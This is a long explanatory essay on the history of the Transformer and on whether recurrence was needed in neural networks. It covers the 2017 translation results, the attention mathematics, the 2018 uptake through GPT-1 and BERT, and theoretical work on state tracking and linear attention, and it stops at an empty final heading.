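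Kalchbrenner and colleagues had rejected attention partly because of the computation needed to score every pair of words. Gehring and colleagues found that going from one layer of attention to five slowed training by only 4%. They also noted that the decoder in their English–French system had access to at most the last 25 words of its own translation. The system still beat GNMT, which suggests that a translation system needs little long-range memory of its own output.

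The attention layers contributed. In a smaller version of the network, attention in all five decoder layers gave 21.63 BLEU, while attention in a single layer gave between 20.24 and 21.31, depending on the layer. Gehring and colleagues did not report an experiment that kept attention and removed the convolutions.

### Reasons to expect recurrence to last

Two months before that result, Britz, Goldie and colleagues at Google published *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), the largest comparison of translation architectures up to then. They used more than 250,000 hours of GPU time, or about 28 years on a single GPU, to test different word vector sizes, types of recurrent unit, numbers of layers, forms of attention and methods of choosing the output words. They remarked that training took so much computation that researchers kept to "well-established architectures",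 and they too tested only recurrent designs.

In one experiment, Britz and colleagues tested how much the decoder relied on its hidden state. They reasoned that a decoder with attention might not need gates to preserve its memory, because it could make nearly all its decisions from the current input and the source sentence. When they replaced the decoder's gated units with plain tanh units, BLEU fell from 21.78 to 15.38. The drop somewhat surprised them. They concluded that the decoder does carry information through its own state over many steps, though they allowed that the gates might instead be needed to block irrelevant inputs. Models without attention scored even lower, at most 11.57 BLEU.

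This result was probably the most relevant evidence in March 2017 against replacing recurrence with attention, but it didn't test that replacement directly. A decoder with plain tanh units is still recurrent. It lacks the gates that made recurrence trainable, and it was given no other way to use its earlier output. Gehring and colleagues soon showed that a decoder could use a window of 25 words instead.

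Britz and colleagues also found that training made much larger updates to the decoder's states in models with attention. They suggested that attention therefore works less as a memory than as a "weighted skip connection", a shortcut that helps error signals pass through the network. If so, attention might be valuable mainly because recurrent networks are hard to train, and it was unclear how much it would add to a network that was easier to train.

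Recurrent translation models were also still improving. *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation* (Miceli Barone, Helcl and colleagues, 2017), published a month after the Transformer paper, reported an average gain of 1.5 BLEU over a strong shallow model from combining two ways of making a recurrent network deeper. That is more than the half point by which the convolutional network had beaten GNMT on English to German, although the baselines differ.

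### What a reader could have concluded in May 2017

The need for a faster alternative to recurrence was clear, and Gehring and colleagues had shown that a faster model need not be less accurate. The parts of the Transformer were also available. Parikh and colleagues had used self-attention without recurrence, Daniluk and colleagues had separated keys from values, and Lin and colleagues had computed many weighted averages side by side. Gehring and colleagues had built a network that worked at full scale and combined position vectors with dot-product attention in every decoder layer.

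The outcome was much harder to foresee. Apart from the memory network's mediocre language model, the attention-only results discussed here came from artificial tests and from choosing one of three labels for a pair of short sentences. None of these models had translated anything. The networks that translated without recurrence used convolutions to mix information within each sentence, and a recurrent system still held the best English–German score. At the time, convolutions with attention looked like a better bet to succeed the LSTM than attention alone.

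The evidence justified trying attention alone. Parikh and colleagues had shown that attention could learn useful relations between words with few parameters, and Gehring and colleagues had shown that it took little time to compute on sentences. The strongest objection was that Britz and colleagues' decoder failed without gates, but that decoder was a weakened recurrent network. So a researcher with enough GPUs had good reason to stack several layers of self-attention and train them on translation, but could not have predicted from published results that the network would beat the convolutional one.

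## How was the Transformer found, and what did people expect of it?

Jakob Uszkoreit, a researcher at Google, began looking for an alternative to recurrence because LSTMs trained too slowly to use all of Google's data. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he recalled that, to his knowledge, Google never trained GNMT on all the translated text it had collected for its older phrase-based system. Google's search engine supplied a thousand to ten thousand times as much text. On search problems, Uszkoreit's group found that feed-forward networks that simply averaged word vectors could beat LSTMs. These networks trained 10 to 20 times as fast, and sometimes 100, so they could learn from far more data.

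Averaging discards word order, so such a network can't distinguish a request for Italian restaurants from a request for all restaurants except Italian ones. Uszkoreit wanted a network that kept most of the speed but could relate words to one another. Self-attention was an obvious candidate for him because he had co-authored Parikh's 2016 paper on sentence pairs.

Uszkoreit explained the idea on a podcast, Pushkin's *The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine* (2025), using the sentence "The frog didn't cross the road because it was too tired". His network would look at all the words at once, process each one more simply than an LSTM would, and repeat this five or six times. In one pass, it could combine the word "it" with information from both "frog" and "road". In a later pass, it could use "tired" to determine that "it" meant the frog.

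Many colleagues were doubtful. Uszkoreit told the journalist Steven Levy, for a history of the paper in *Wired* (2024), that the idea raised eyebrows because it threw out the existing architectures. His father, the computational linguist Hans Uszkoreit, also disagreed with him about it. The doubts were reasonable, since the best published evidence for using attention alone came from a task in which word order hardly mattered.

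### From hunch to working model

The project got going partly because Illia Polosukhin, a manager in Uszkoreit's part of Google, had decided to leave and start a company. He handed over his team and, while he waited for his co-founder, had a few months when he could use Google's computers and had "nothing to lose", as Uszkoreit told Pushkin. Polosukhin and Ashish Vaswani built the first models. Uszkoreit remembers that many months passed before the results suggested the models were more than a curiosity. According to Levy's history, the early versions translated only about as well as LSTM systems.

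Noam Shazeer joined the project after he overheard colleagues in a hallway proposing to replace LSTMs with attention. The reason he gave in *AI Transformed*, an interview with The Batch, had more to do with hardware than with language. Modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. A chip that multiplies a single vector by a table of weights spends 99% of its time reading the weights from memory. An LSTM therefore has to process many texts at once to make good use of each read, which leads to the memory shortage that Hwang and Sung had described. A network that processes all the words of a text together can use each read for all of them.

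In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer. According to a footnote, Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence, and Shazeer proposed the scaled dot products, the multiple heads and the position signals described below. Niki Parmar tuned and tested "countless model variants", and Llion Jones tried others. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built a new software library, Tensor2Tensor, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

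Some of the design came from removing parts of the model. Jones recalled at a conference held by the chip company NVIDIA in March 2024 that the group had done this to see how much worse the model would get, but that it got better, even without the convolutions. The group therefore had the hunch that attention could replace recurrence before the experiments, but discovered through them that the model didn't need convolutions either.

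Uszkoreit told a16z that the Transformer needed attention mechanisms from earlier papers, better optimisers and very fast code, and did not come from a single spark of imagination. He doubted that anyone was a leading expert in all three areas.

### How the Transformer works

The Transformer is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the source sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, then revises these vectors in six successive layers. Each layer first uses self-attention to combine information from different positions in the sentence, then processes each position separately.

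For self-attention, the layer multiplies the vector x of each word by three learned matrices:

q = x W_Q,  k = x W_K,  v = x W_V

The query q represents what the word is looking for, the key k is what other words' queries are compared with, and the value v is the content that the word passes on. Bahdanau's decoder had used its own state as the query and each encoder vector as both key and value. To update a word, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every word in the sentence, including its own. It divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, applies a softmax, and averages the values with the resulting weights. For all words at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in the matrices Q, K and V, this is

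Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d_k) V

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, used the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Suppose that keys have four entries, so that √d_k is 2, and that the query of "bank" is (2, 0, 2, 0). With made-up keys for three of the words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight |
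|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| after | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| river | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |

The new vector for "bank" is then mostly the value of "river", which marks this bank as a riverbank. Uszkoreit reported that the English-French model attended to "river" in this sentence.

Without the division, "river" would have received a weight of 0.87. The effect is much greater with the Transformer's 64-entry keys. If the entries of queries and keys are independent and vary around 0 with a variance of 1, their dot products have a typical size of √64, or 8. When two scores differ by 8, the softmax gives one word almost 3,000 times the weight of the other. Nearly all the weight then goes to one word, and small changes to the scores barely change the weights, so there is almost no gradient for training. Dividing by 8 reduces the typical difference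 to about 1, and the factor to 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this problem explained why Britz and colleagues had found that plain dot products did worse than Bahdanau's scoring when the vectors were large.

A single weighted average blurs together the information it combines, so each layer runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices. One head might connect a pronoun to its noun while another connects a verb to its object. Each head produces 64 numbers. Joining the eight results gives 512 numbers again, and a further matrix mixes them. The eight heads together take about as much computation as one head with 512-entry keys.

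After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position on its own:

FFN(x) = max(0, x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

The feed-forward network expands the vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512. The layer adds the output of each stage, attention and feed-forward, to that stage's input and rescales the sum. This addition gives error signals a direct path back through the stack of layers, much as the LSTM's memory cell gives them one back through time.

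The decoder also has six layers. In its self-attention, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Each layer has an extra attention stage in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder, as in Bahdanau's model. In training, the correct translation is known, so the decoder can process all its positions at once, but it still has to translate a new sentence one word at a time.

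None of this depends on word order, so the model needs a separate signal for position. Before the first layer, it adds to each word's vector a list of sines and cosines:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position and i numbers the pairs of entries. The first pair is (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, -0.42) at position 2. Each later pair changes more slowly than the one before it. Moving a fixed number of words along the sentence rotates each pair by a fixed angle. A matrix can perform this rotation, so Vaswani and colleagues expected the model to learn easily to attend to, say, the word three places back.

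### The case against recurrence

Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer on three measures: how much computation a layer needs, how many of its steps must run one after another, and how far a signal has to travel between the two most distant words. In the table, n is the number of words, d the size of the vectors, k the width of a convolution, and r the number of neighbours each word can attend to in restricted self-attention. The entries show how each quantity grows, leaving out constant factors.

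| Layer | Computation | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | 1 | log_k(n) |
| Restricted self-attention | r × n × d | 1 | n / r |

For a sentence of 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention takes about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer takes 13 million. At 512 words they take the same number, and at 5,000 words self-attention takes about ten times as many as the recurrent layer. The convolutional path length assumes filters with growing gaps, as in ByteNet. With ordinary filters, it grows in proportion to n / k.

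The first column overstates the Transformer's advantage because it omits the feed-forward network in each layer, whose computation grows with n × d², just as a recurrent layer's does. The other two columns provide a stronger argument, since a recurrent layer needs about 50 steps for the 50-word sentence and self-attention needs one. Vaswani and colleagues argued that short paths make distant relations easier to learn, but they did not report separate results for long sentences, so the paper supports the claim about speed much better than the claim about distance.

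### The results

The base model had 65 million parameters and trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs. The big model had 213 million and trained for three and a half days. The table compares both models with earlier systems. An ensemble combines several separately trained networks. The last column gives the estimated computation used in training for English–German, in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training computation |
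|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, with reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 |
| Convolutional, with attention | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 |
| LSTM with a mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

On English–German, even the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the computation of the least demanding competitor in the table. On English–French, the base model scored below all the other systems listed. Vaswani and colleagues gave the big model's score as 41.0 in the version for the December conference, above any earlier single network but below the convolutional ensemble. The later version gives 41.8, which puts the big model first. It used about a fifth of the computation that the mixture of experts had needed for English–French.

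To find out which parts mattered, Vaswani and colleagues changed the base model one feature at a time and measured BLEU on a different English–German test set.

| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 entries instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| Learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
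| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |

The last two rows concern training. Dropout sets random entries to zero so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them, and label smoothing trains it to be slightly less certain of each word. Leaving out dropout hurt performance more than going from eight heads to one. None of the experiments replaced self-attention with an LSTM while keeping everything else the same, so a reader in 2017 could not tell how much of the gain over recurrent systems came from the architecture and how much from a good training recipe.

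The model also did well at a second task, finding the grammatical phrases in English sentences. With 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, it scored 91.3 out of 100, against 88.3 for an earlier recurrent encoder-decoder and 91.7 for the best specialised parser trained on the same data, which was also recurrent.

### What people expected in 2017

In their conclusion, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they were "excited about the future of attention-based models". They planned to apply the Transformer to images, audio and video, to restrict attention to nearby positions so that the model could handle large inputs, and to generate output less sequentially. In his August blog post, Uszkoreit repeated the ambition for images and video and called the architecture "particularly well suited for language understanding". Neither text proposes training one large model on general text and then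 using it for many tasks, which is what later made the Transformer famous.

NIPS (2017), the conference where the paper appeared, published three reviews, all favourable. The first reviewer considered the paper "a clear accept" and expected it to affect language processing almost immediately. They wrote that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel in themselves" and that the achievement was in combining them and getting the details right. They had rebuilt the model and found that plain gradient descent, which works for LSTMs, seemed to fail on it, and that the schedule for the size of the weight updates mattered a lot. Someone who had tried the same architecture with the usual training method for LSTMs might well have concluded that attention alone didn't work. The second reviewer asked for the missing test on long sentences and for significance tests on the variations.

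Opinion outside the field was more mixed. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, later looked up the first discussion of the paper on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Most commenters were interested or admiring, some did not understand the paper, and others thought it would probably be out of date within months. One asked what it could do for capsule networks.

In late 2017, capsule networks, Geoffrey Hinton's proposal for improving image recognition, attracted at least as much excitement as the Transformer. That November, *Dynamic routing between capsules* (2017), a post on the blog The Morning Paper, named them among three recent subjects of "big excitement", along with DeepMind's Go programs and a theory of how deep networks learn. Capsule networks required a lot of computation and were hard to train, and they never outperformed convolutional networks by enough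 to justify the trouble. Anyone judging architectures by how much people talked about them would have had little reason to prefer the Transformer.

Specialists grew more interested during the year. Uszkoreit told Pushkin that at the conference in December, the crowd around the group's poster was so large that security had to move people out of the hall at the end of the evening. He compared the group to a "cool hipster band" rather than the Beatles, because the work still seemed very specific. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey of the field, gave the Transformer one subsection and credited it with shorter training and "positive results".

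### The uptake in 2018

Recurrent networks had one of their greatest successes in February 2018, when Matthew Peters and colleagues presented ELMo. It trained LSTMs to predict words in a large body of text, then gave their hidden states to other models as representations of each word in context. Adding ELMo set new records on six quite different language tasks. The important idea, learning first from unlabelled text and then from a specific task, worked well with recurrence.

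In June, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to a Transformer. Their model, now known as GPT-1, used only the decoder half. It learned to predict the next word in thousands of books, then received a little further training for each task, and it set records on nine of twelve tasks. Radford and colleagues also ran a comparison that the 2017 paper lacked, in which they replaced the Transformer with an LSTM and kept the rest of the method. The average score fell from 74.7 to 69.1. When they kept the Transformer but skipped the training on books, the score fell to 59.9, a drop more than twice as large. The comparison with the LSTM was not entirely even, because the LSTM had one layer and the Transformer twelve.

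Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google followed with BERT in October. It used the encoder half of the Transformer and learned to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. On a standard collection of language tasks, the larger version averaged 82.1, against 75.1 for GPT-1 and 71.0 for an LSTM system that used ELMo. BERT was also larger than GPT-1 and was trained on more text, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the architecture either. But language researchers could see from them that the most accurate way to use unlabelled text now involved a Transformer. A forecaster could have been confident of the outcome for language tasks by the end of 2018, about a year and a half after the Transformer paper.

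### Did the inventors foresee it?

The inventors foresaw more than most people did. They expected the Transformer to be useful well beyond translation, and Uszkoreit told Pushkin that by December 2017 they had early models for images and prototypes for genomic data and protein structure. He had become convinced that the design was special once it had the best results on more than one translation task with about a tenth of the computation, and was still improving quickly. He based this on unpublished experiments that outsiders could not have seen.

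The Transformer's inventors did not foresee how people would use it. Shazeer told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by how well a Transformer trained once, at great expense, could then be adapted cheaply to all sorts of problems, a development he dated to BERT. Uszkoreit says he saw something exciting happening in 2018 and 2019 but was still surprised when ChatGPT, which in his view did not go far beyond earlier language models, became the fastest-growing consumer product ever.

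Later events can easily colour such memories, but Google's conduct at the time supports them. The company filed patents on the Transformer, published the design and released the code. Uszkoreit attributed the publication and release partly to a belief at Google that open research benefits everyone, and partly to the distance between the research groups and the product teams. Because of that distance, Google may not have guarded the work as it would have guarded an earlier trade secret.

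## What did researchers think recurrence was for, and were they right?

The colleagues who doubted Uszkoreit were defending their field's standard practice. Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, described it in a tutorial at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. On 27 May, about two weeks before the Transformer paper, Synced's *Representations for Language* (2017) quoted him as saying that for any language task you should "throw your data into a bi-directional long-short term memory network" and add attention to improve the flow of information. Such a network reads the text in both directions, like Bahdanau's encoder. As quoted, Manning was giving practical advice, not claiming that recurrence was necessary, and he already assumed that attention would be added to it.

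*Deep Learning for NLP Best Practices*, a guide from July 2017, mentions a "running joke" that an LSTM with attention would give the best results on any task. According to the guide, this had been true for two years, but the field was slowly moving away from these models. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* reports that bidirectional LSTMs were also popular and successful in a competition in judging sentence pairs.

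Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018) pointed out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* that the studies supporting this habit mostly compared recurrent networks with one another. In a 2015 study, researchers tried more than ten thousand recurrent designs and concluded that if much better ones than the LSTM existed, they were "not trivial to find". This was good evidence that the LSTM was close to the best recurrent network, but it was not evidence about other kinds of network.

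Researchers also had reasons to expect recurrence to matter. Words come in order, a hidden state can in principle carry information across any distance, recurrent networks can in theory compute anything a computer can, and nested grammar seems to require step-by-step processing.

### Language arrives in order

People hear and read words one after another, and a recurrent network processes them the same way. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) thought recurrence should help a decoder in particular, because it writes one word at a time and has to keep track of what it has written.

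Respecting order only requires that a prediction at step t not depend on anything after step t. A convolution that looks only backwards meets this condition, and so does the Transformer's decoder, which gives later positions a weight of zero. The bidirectional LSTM, the most popular recurrent network in 2017, did not meet it, because its backward half can't start until the sentence is complete. So the argument that order requires recurrence was weak for encoders from the start.

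Chen and colleagues had evidence about decoders. They worked at Google, and two of them, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, had helped invent the Transformer. To find out how much of its success came from the training techniques that had arrived with it, they rebuilt Google's recurrent translation system with those techniques, including multiple attention heads and label smoothing. They then swapped encoders and decoders between the improved recurrent system and the big Transformer. The table gives BLEU scores for English–French.

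| Encoder | Decoder | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | 40.73 |
| Recurrent | Recurrent | 41.00 |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 41.12 |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 39.92 |

The recurrent decoder scored higher with either encoder, by 0.4 points with the Transformer encoder and 1.1 with the recurrent one. Stacking four Transformer layers on an already trained recurrent encoder raised the score to 41.67. Each score is an average over the last part of a single training run. Repeated runs might differ by more than the smaller gaps in the table, so the evidence for the recurrent decoder is suggestive at best.

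The field chose the Transformer even though the mixed designs had higher scores on the older English–German and English–French tests. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that virtually all systems in the main translation competition of 2018 used the Transformer. Speed was probably a major reason. In training, the improved recurrent system processed 30 sentence pairs a second on each GPU, compared with 50 for the big Transformer. Chen and colleagues made up the difference by using 32 GPUs instead of 16, which few groups would have done for a quarter of a BLEU point.

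### A state can carry unlimited history

A convolutional network has a fixed window, while nothing in a recurrent network's update rule limits how far back its information can come from. Bai and colleagues tested whether trained recurrent networks actually use information from far back. In their copying task, the network reads ten random digits from 1 to 8, then a long run of zeros, and must reproduce the ten digits. Guessing gives an accuracy of 12.5%. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the gap reached 50 steps, and a simpler gated network's did so before 200. A convolutional network of the same size scored 100% at every length they tried.

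Ten digits with eight possible values amount to 30 bits, which the LSTM's state could easily hold. Training must therefore have failed to find weights that would preserve the digits. The comparison also favoured the convolutional network, because Bai and colleagues made its window long enough for the task. But this further weakens the argument from unlimited memory, since a fixed window of sufficient length worked better than a state with no set limit on how far back it could carry information.

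The results on real data were less one-sided. In the image test below, the network reads a handwritten digit one pixel at a time. LAMBADA is a collection of passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the earlier sentences.

| Test | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy | 87.2% | 99.0% |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 78.9 | 88.7 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 48.4 | 45.2 |
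| LAMBADA, perplexity | 4,186 | 1,279 |

The LSTM won on the Penn Treebank, the smallest of the three text collections. Bai and colleagues took its scores on the other two from earlier work, so those comparisons are less strict. They concluded that the dominance of recurrent networks might be "largely a vestige of history" and recommended convolutional networks as the natural starting point for sequences. They published this in March 2018, nine months after the Transformer paper, so researchers could correctly judge that recurrence was dispensable and still back a different successor.

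Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, approached the question mathematically. They call a recurrent network stable if each step brings any two hidden states closer together, so that for some λ below 1

‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖

where φ is the update rule, h and h′ are two states, and x is the input that both receive. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and that two texts differ only in their first half, then continue with the same 50 words. At the end, the difference between the two states is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or half a percent, of what it was at the halfway point. A network that restarts from zero and reads only the last k words therefore makes almost the same predictions as one that has read everything, provided k is large enough. That shortened network is a feed-forward network with k layers that share their weights. Miller and Hardt proved that the equivalence also holds during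 training, if the size of the weight updates shrinks quickly enough.

Ordinary recurrent networks needn't be stable, so Miller and Hardt constrained some to be stable and measured how much worse they performed. On four tasks, simple recurrent networks did about equally well with and without the constraint. Constrained LSTMs predicted Bach chorales as well as unconstrained ones and were only slightly worse at labelling the words of flight queries, but their perplexity on Wikipedia text was 113.2, compared with 95.7 without the constraint.

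Miller and Hardt attributed this result to their constraint, which was stricter than stability requires, rather than to the loss of long memory. In the unconstrained LSTMs, run on real text, differences between states shrank over stretches of about 100 words, and restricting the networks to a limited number of recent words, k, did little harm. Miller and Hardt conjectured that a feed-forward network can always approximate a recurrent network trained in practice. But they did not conclude that recurrence was unnecessary, because the restricted network needs k times as many weights if its layers don't share them, and because the recurrent form may still help a network to learn.

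So although recurrent language models could in principle remember text of any length, in practice their memory reached back about 100 words. Longer memory may still be useful. As Miller and Hardt noted, when a stable network performs as well as an unstable one, either the task doesn't need long memory or the unstable network doesn't have it.

### Recurrent networks can compute anything

In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published a proof that recurrent networks are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can. Language researchers were still citing the result in 2017 and 2018. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) mentions it as a theoretical strength of even the simplest recurrent networks. Chen and colleagues cited it when they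 ranked recurrent networks among the most expressive.

The proof depends on numbers with unlimited digits, which let a network store a list of any length in a single number. For example, it can store 3, 1, 4 as 0.314. To put a 2 at the front, it divides by ten and adds 0.2, which gives 0.2314. Real networks use numbers of 16 or 32 bits, which hold only a few digits. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds at most 32,000 bits, so the network can't carry out a computation that needs more memory than that.

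Theorists showed in 2019 that Transformers are also Turing complete if their numbers have unlimited precision, so Turing completeness is no reason to prefer recurrence. A reader in 2017 didn't have this result, but could have seen that the theorem about recurrent networks was a poor guide to real networks because it assumed unlimited precision. Chen and colleagues also noted that recurrent networks are notoriously hard to train.

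### Nested grammar needs step-by-step processing

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. To choose the right form, a model has to treat "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit with "keys" at its head. Such units can nest to any depth, and a network that updates a state as each one opens and closes seems well suited to them.

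Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, compared LSTMs and Transformers on sentences like this one. They trained some models to predict the next word and others to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. LSTMs were slightly but consistently more accurate on both tasks, and their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of misleading nouns in between. This is the opposite of what the Transformer's design would suggest, since it can connect any two words in one step. Tran and colleagues proposed that an LSTM has to learn more about sentence structure because it must compress everything into one state.

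Their other task used an artificial language of six symbols with "and", "or" and "not". The model had to determine how two formulas relate, for instance that "not (d or (f or c))" implies "not (c and (not d))". The two architectures did about equally well when the training examples had up to 12 logical operators. When the examples had at most six, the LSTM did better, both on formulas that short and on longer ones. Tran and colleagues concluded that recurrence "should not be sacrificed for efficiency" where hierarchical structure matters.

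Tran and colleagues had tuned both architectures carefully, but the models were small, with at most four layers and 512 units. In the next-word experiment, the LSTM was slightly better at language modelling overall, with a perplexity of 67.1 against the Transformer's 69.1, so some of its lead on verbs may have had nothing to do with nesting. The logic results indicate that recurrence helps a network generalise from a limited range of examples, but the Transformer also learned nested structure when the examples covered the full range. A year later Yoav Goldberg, one of the researchers who had devised the verb test, found that BERT did remarkably well on it. BERT had seen far more text than Tran's models and could also read the words after the verb, so Goldberg's result doesn't refute theirs, but it removed most of the practical reason to worry that Transformers would handle nesting poorly.

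The premise that recurrent networks handle nesting well was also in dispute. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that recurrent networks too had only a limited ability to represent structure and generalise it to unfamiliar sentences. Tran and colleagues' own experiments support his suspicion that models could score well despite this weakness. Models that ignored word order reached 77% on the SNLI sentence pairs that Parikh had used, but less than 59% on the logic task.

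### What recurrence buys

A better argument for recurrence came from theorists after the Transformer had displaced recurrent networks. A recurrent network performs one more sequential step for each word it reads, while a Transformer performs only as many as it has layers, however long the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this limits a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic precision to problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages. More speculatively, they suggested that any architecture as easy to parallelise would have similar limits, so the property that makes Transformers fast to train would also limit what they can compute.

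The standard illustration is a series of swaps. Put balls A, B, C, D and E in positions 1 to 5, then swap the balls in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 4 and 2:

| After | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap 4 and 2 | C | D | E | B | A |

Ball E ends in position 3. Reversing the order of the first two swaps would put it in position 1, so counting the swaps of each kind isn't enough to find it. By contrast, counting is enough to tell whether a light is on after many flips of its switch, because it only matters whether the total is even. A network can add up all the flips at the same time.

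A recurrent network tracks the balls by keeping their current arrangement in its state and updating it at each swap. A parallel method can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, and each doubling of the length adds another, so a network with a fixed number of layers can use this method only up to a certain length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that with five or more balls, this problem is among the hardest of its kind, because any other problem of tracking a finite set of states can be converted into it. Computer scientists widely believe that no method can solve it in a fixed number of stages, however many swaps there are, but they haven't proved it.

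Experiments agree with the theory. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, trained networks on series of rearrangements of five objects and recorded how many layers each network needed to exceed 90% accuracy. One recurrent layer was enough at every length. Transformers needed more layers as the series grew, even for an easier set of rearrangements that a fixed number of stages can handle in theory. Either Transformers can compute even less than the theorem allows, or training fails to find the solution.

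Following a chess game from the moves alone, or tracking the values of variables in a program, can require the same kind of computation. But the theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and a deep Transformer may handle every length that occurs in practice. The theorem also excludes models that read their own output. A language model that writes down the arrangement after each swap, and reads it before the next, performs as many sequential steps as it needs. The written text then serves as a hidden state, so models that reason in writing before they answer recover some of the sequential computation that the Transformer gave up.

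### What a fixed-size state costs

Full self-attention keeps the key and value of every earlier word. To see what a network gives up by keeping a fixed-size state instead, take the Transformer's attention and remove the softmax, so that the weight of word i is simply the dot product of its key with the current query. The output at word t is then

o_t = Σ_(i≤t) v_i (k_iᵀ q_t)

The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

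o_t = (Σ_(i≤t) v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

The part in brackets is a matrix that doesn't depend on the query. Call it S_t. Each new word adds one term to it, so

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

This is a recurrence with a state of fixed size. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues derived a slightly more general form of it in 2020, in *Transformers are RNNs*. Researchers call it linear attention because the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Softmax attention can't be rearranged this way because it takes the exponential of each dot product, and exp(k · q) can't be written exactly as a sum of a fixed number of terms that are each a function of the key times a function of the query.

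Suppose the first word has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1), and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 2). Then

S_2 = [3 0; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), exactly the first value. Now add a third word with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (5, 0). The state becomes [6 4; 1 2], and the same query returns (6, 1). The third key partly overlaps with the first, so 0.6 times its value has leaked into the answer. With two-entry keys, only two words can avoid such overlap. With 128 entries, a common size, 128 can. Full attention also mixes values when keys overlap, but the softmax can suppress the weaker matches, and the original keys and values remain available.

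The limit applies however the network encodes information. A state of 128 × 128 numbers with 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits, and a random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33, so the state can't store more than about 7,900 telephone numbers. Full attention with keys and values of the same size stores 256 numbers for each word, which exceeds the size of that state after 64 words and is about 1,560 times as large after 100,000. Because of this growing store, Transformers need a lot of memory and computation for long texts, but they can look up a detail from the beginning of the text.

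Linear attention avoids the slow training of the older recurrent networks because it has no tanh between steps. In the general form given by Merrill and colleagues, the update is

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

Two such steps in a row combine into one step of the same form, with matrix A_2 A_1. A GPU can therefore merge steps in pairs, like the swaps above, and reach the last state in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the length. In linear attention, A_t leaves the state unchanged. In Mamba, the best-known state-space model, A_t multiplies each entry of the state by its own factor, which depends on the current word and works much like an LSTM's forget gate.

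State-space models look recurrent, and many researchers hoped they would track changing states as LSTMs do. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba has much the same limits as the Transformer, and in their experiments it too needed more layers for longer series. Roughly, this is because multiplying each entry by a series of factors gives the same product in any order, while the result of a series of swaps depends on the order. When Merrill and colleagues let the current input choose the whole matrix A_t, a single layer learned the task. They left open whether this design would be practical for large language models.

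### Recurrence in the models of 2026

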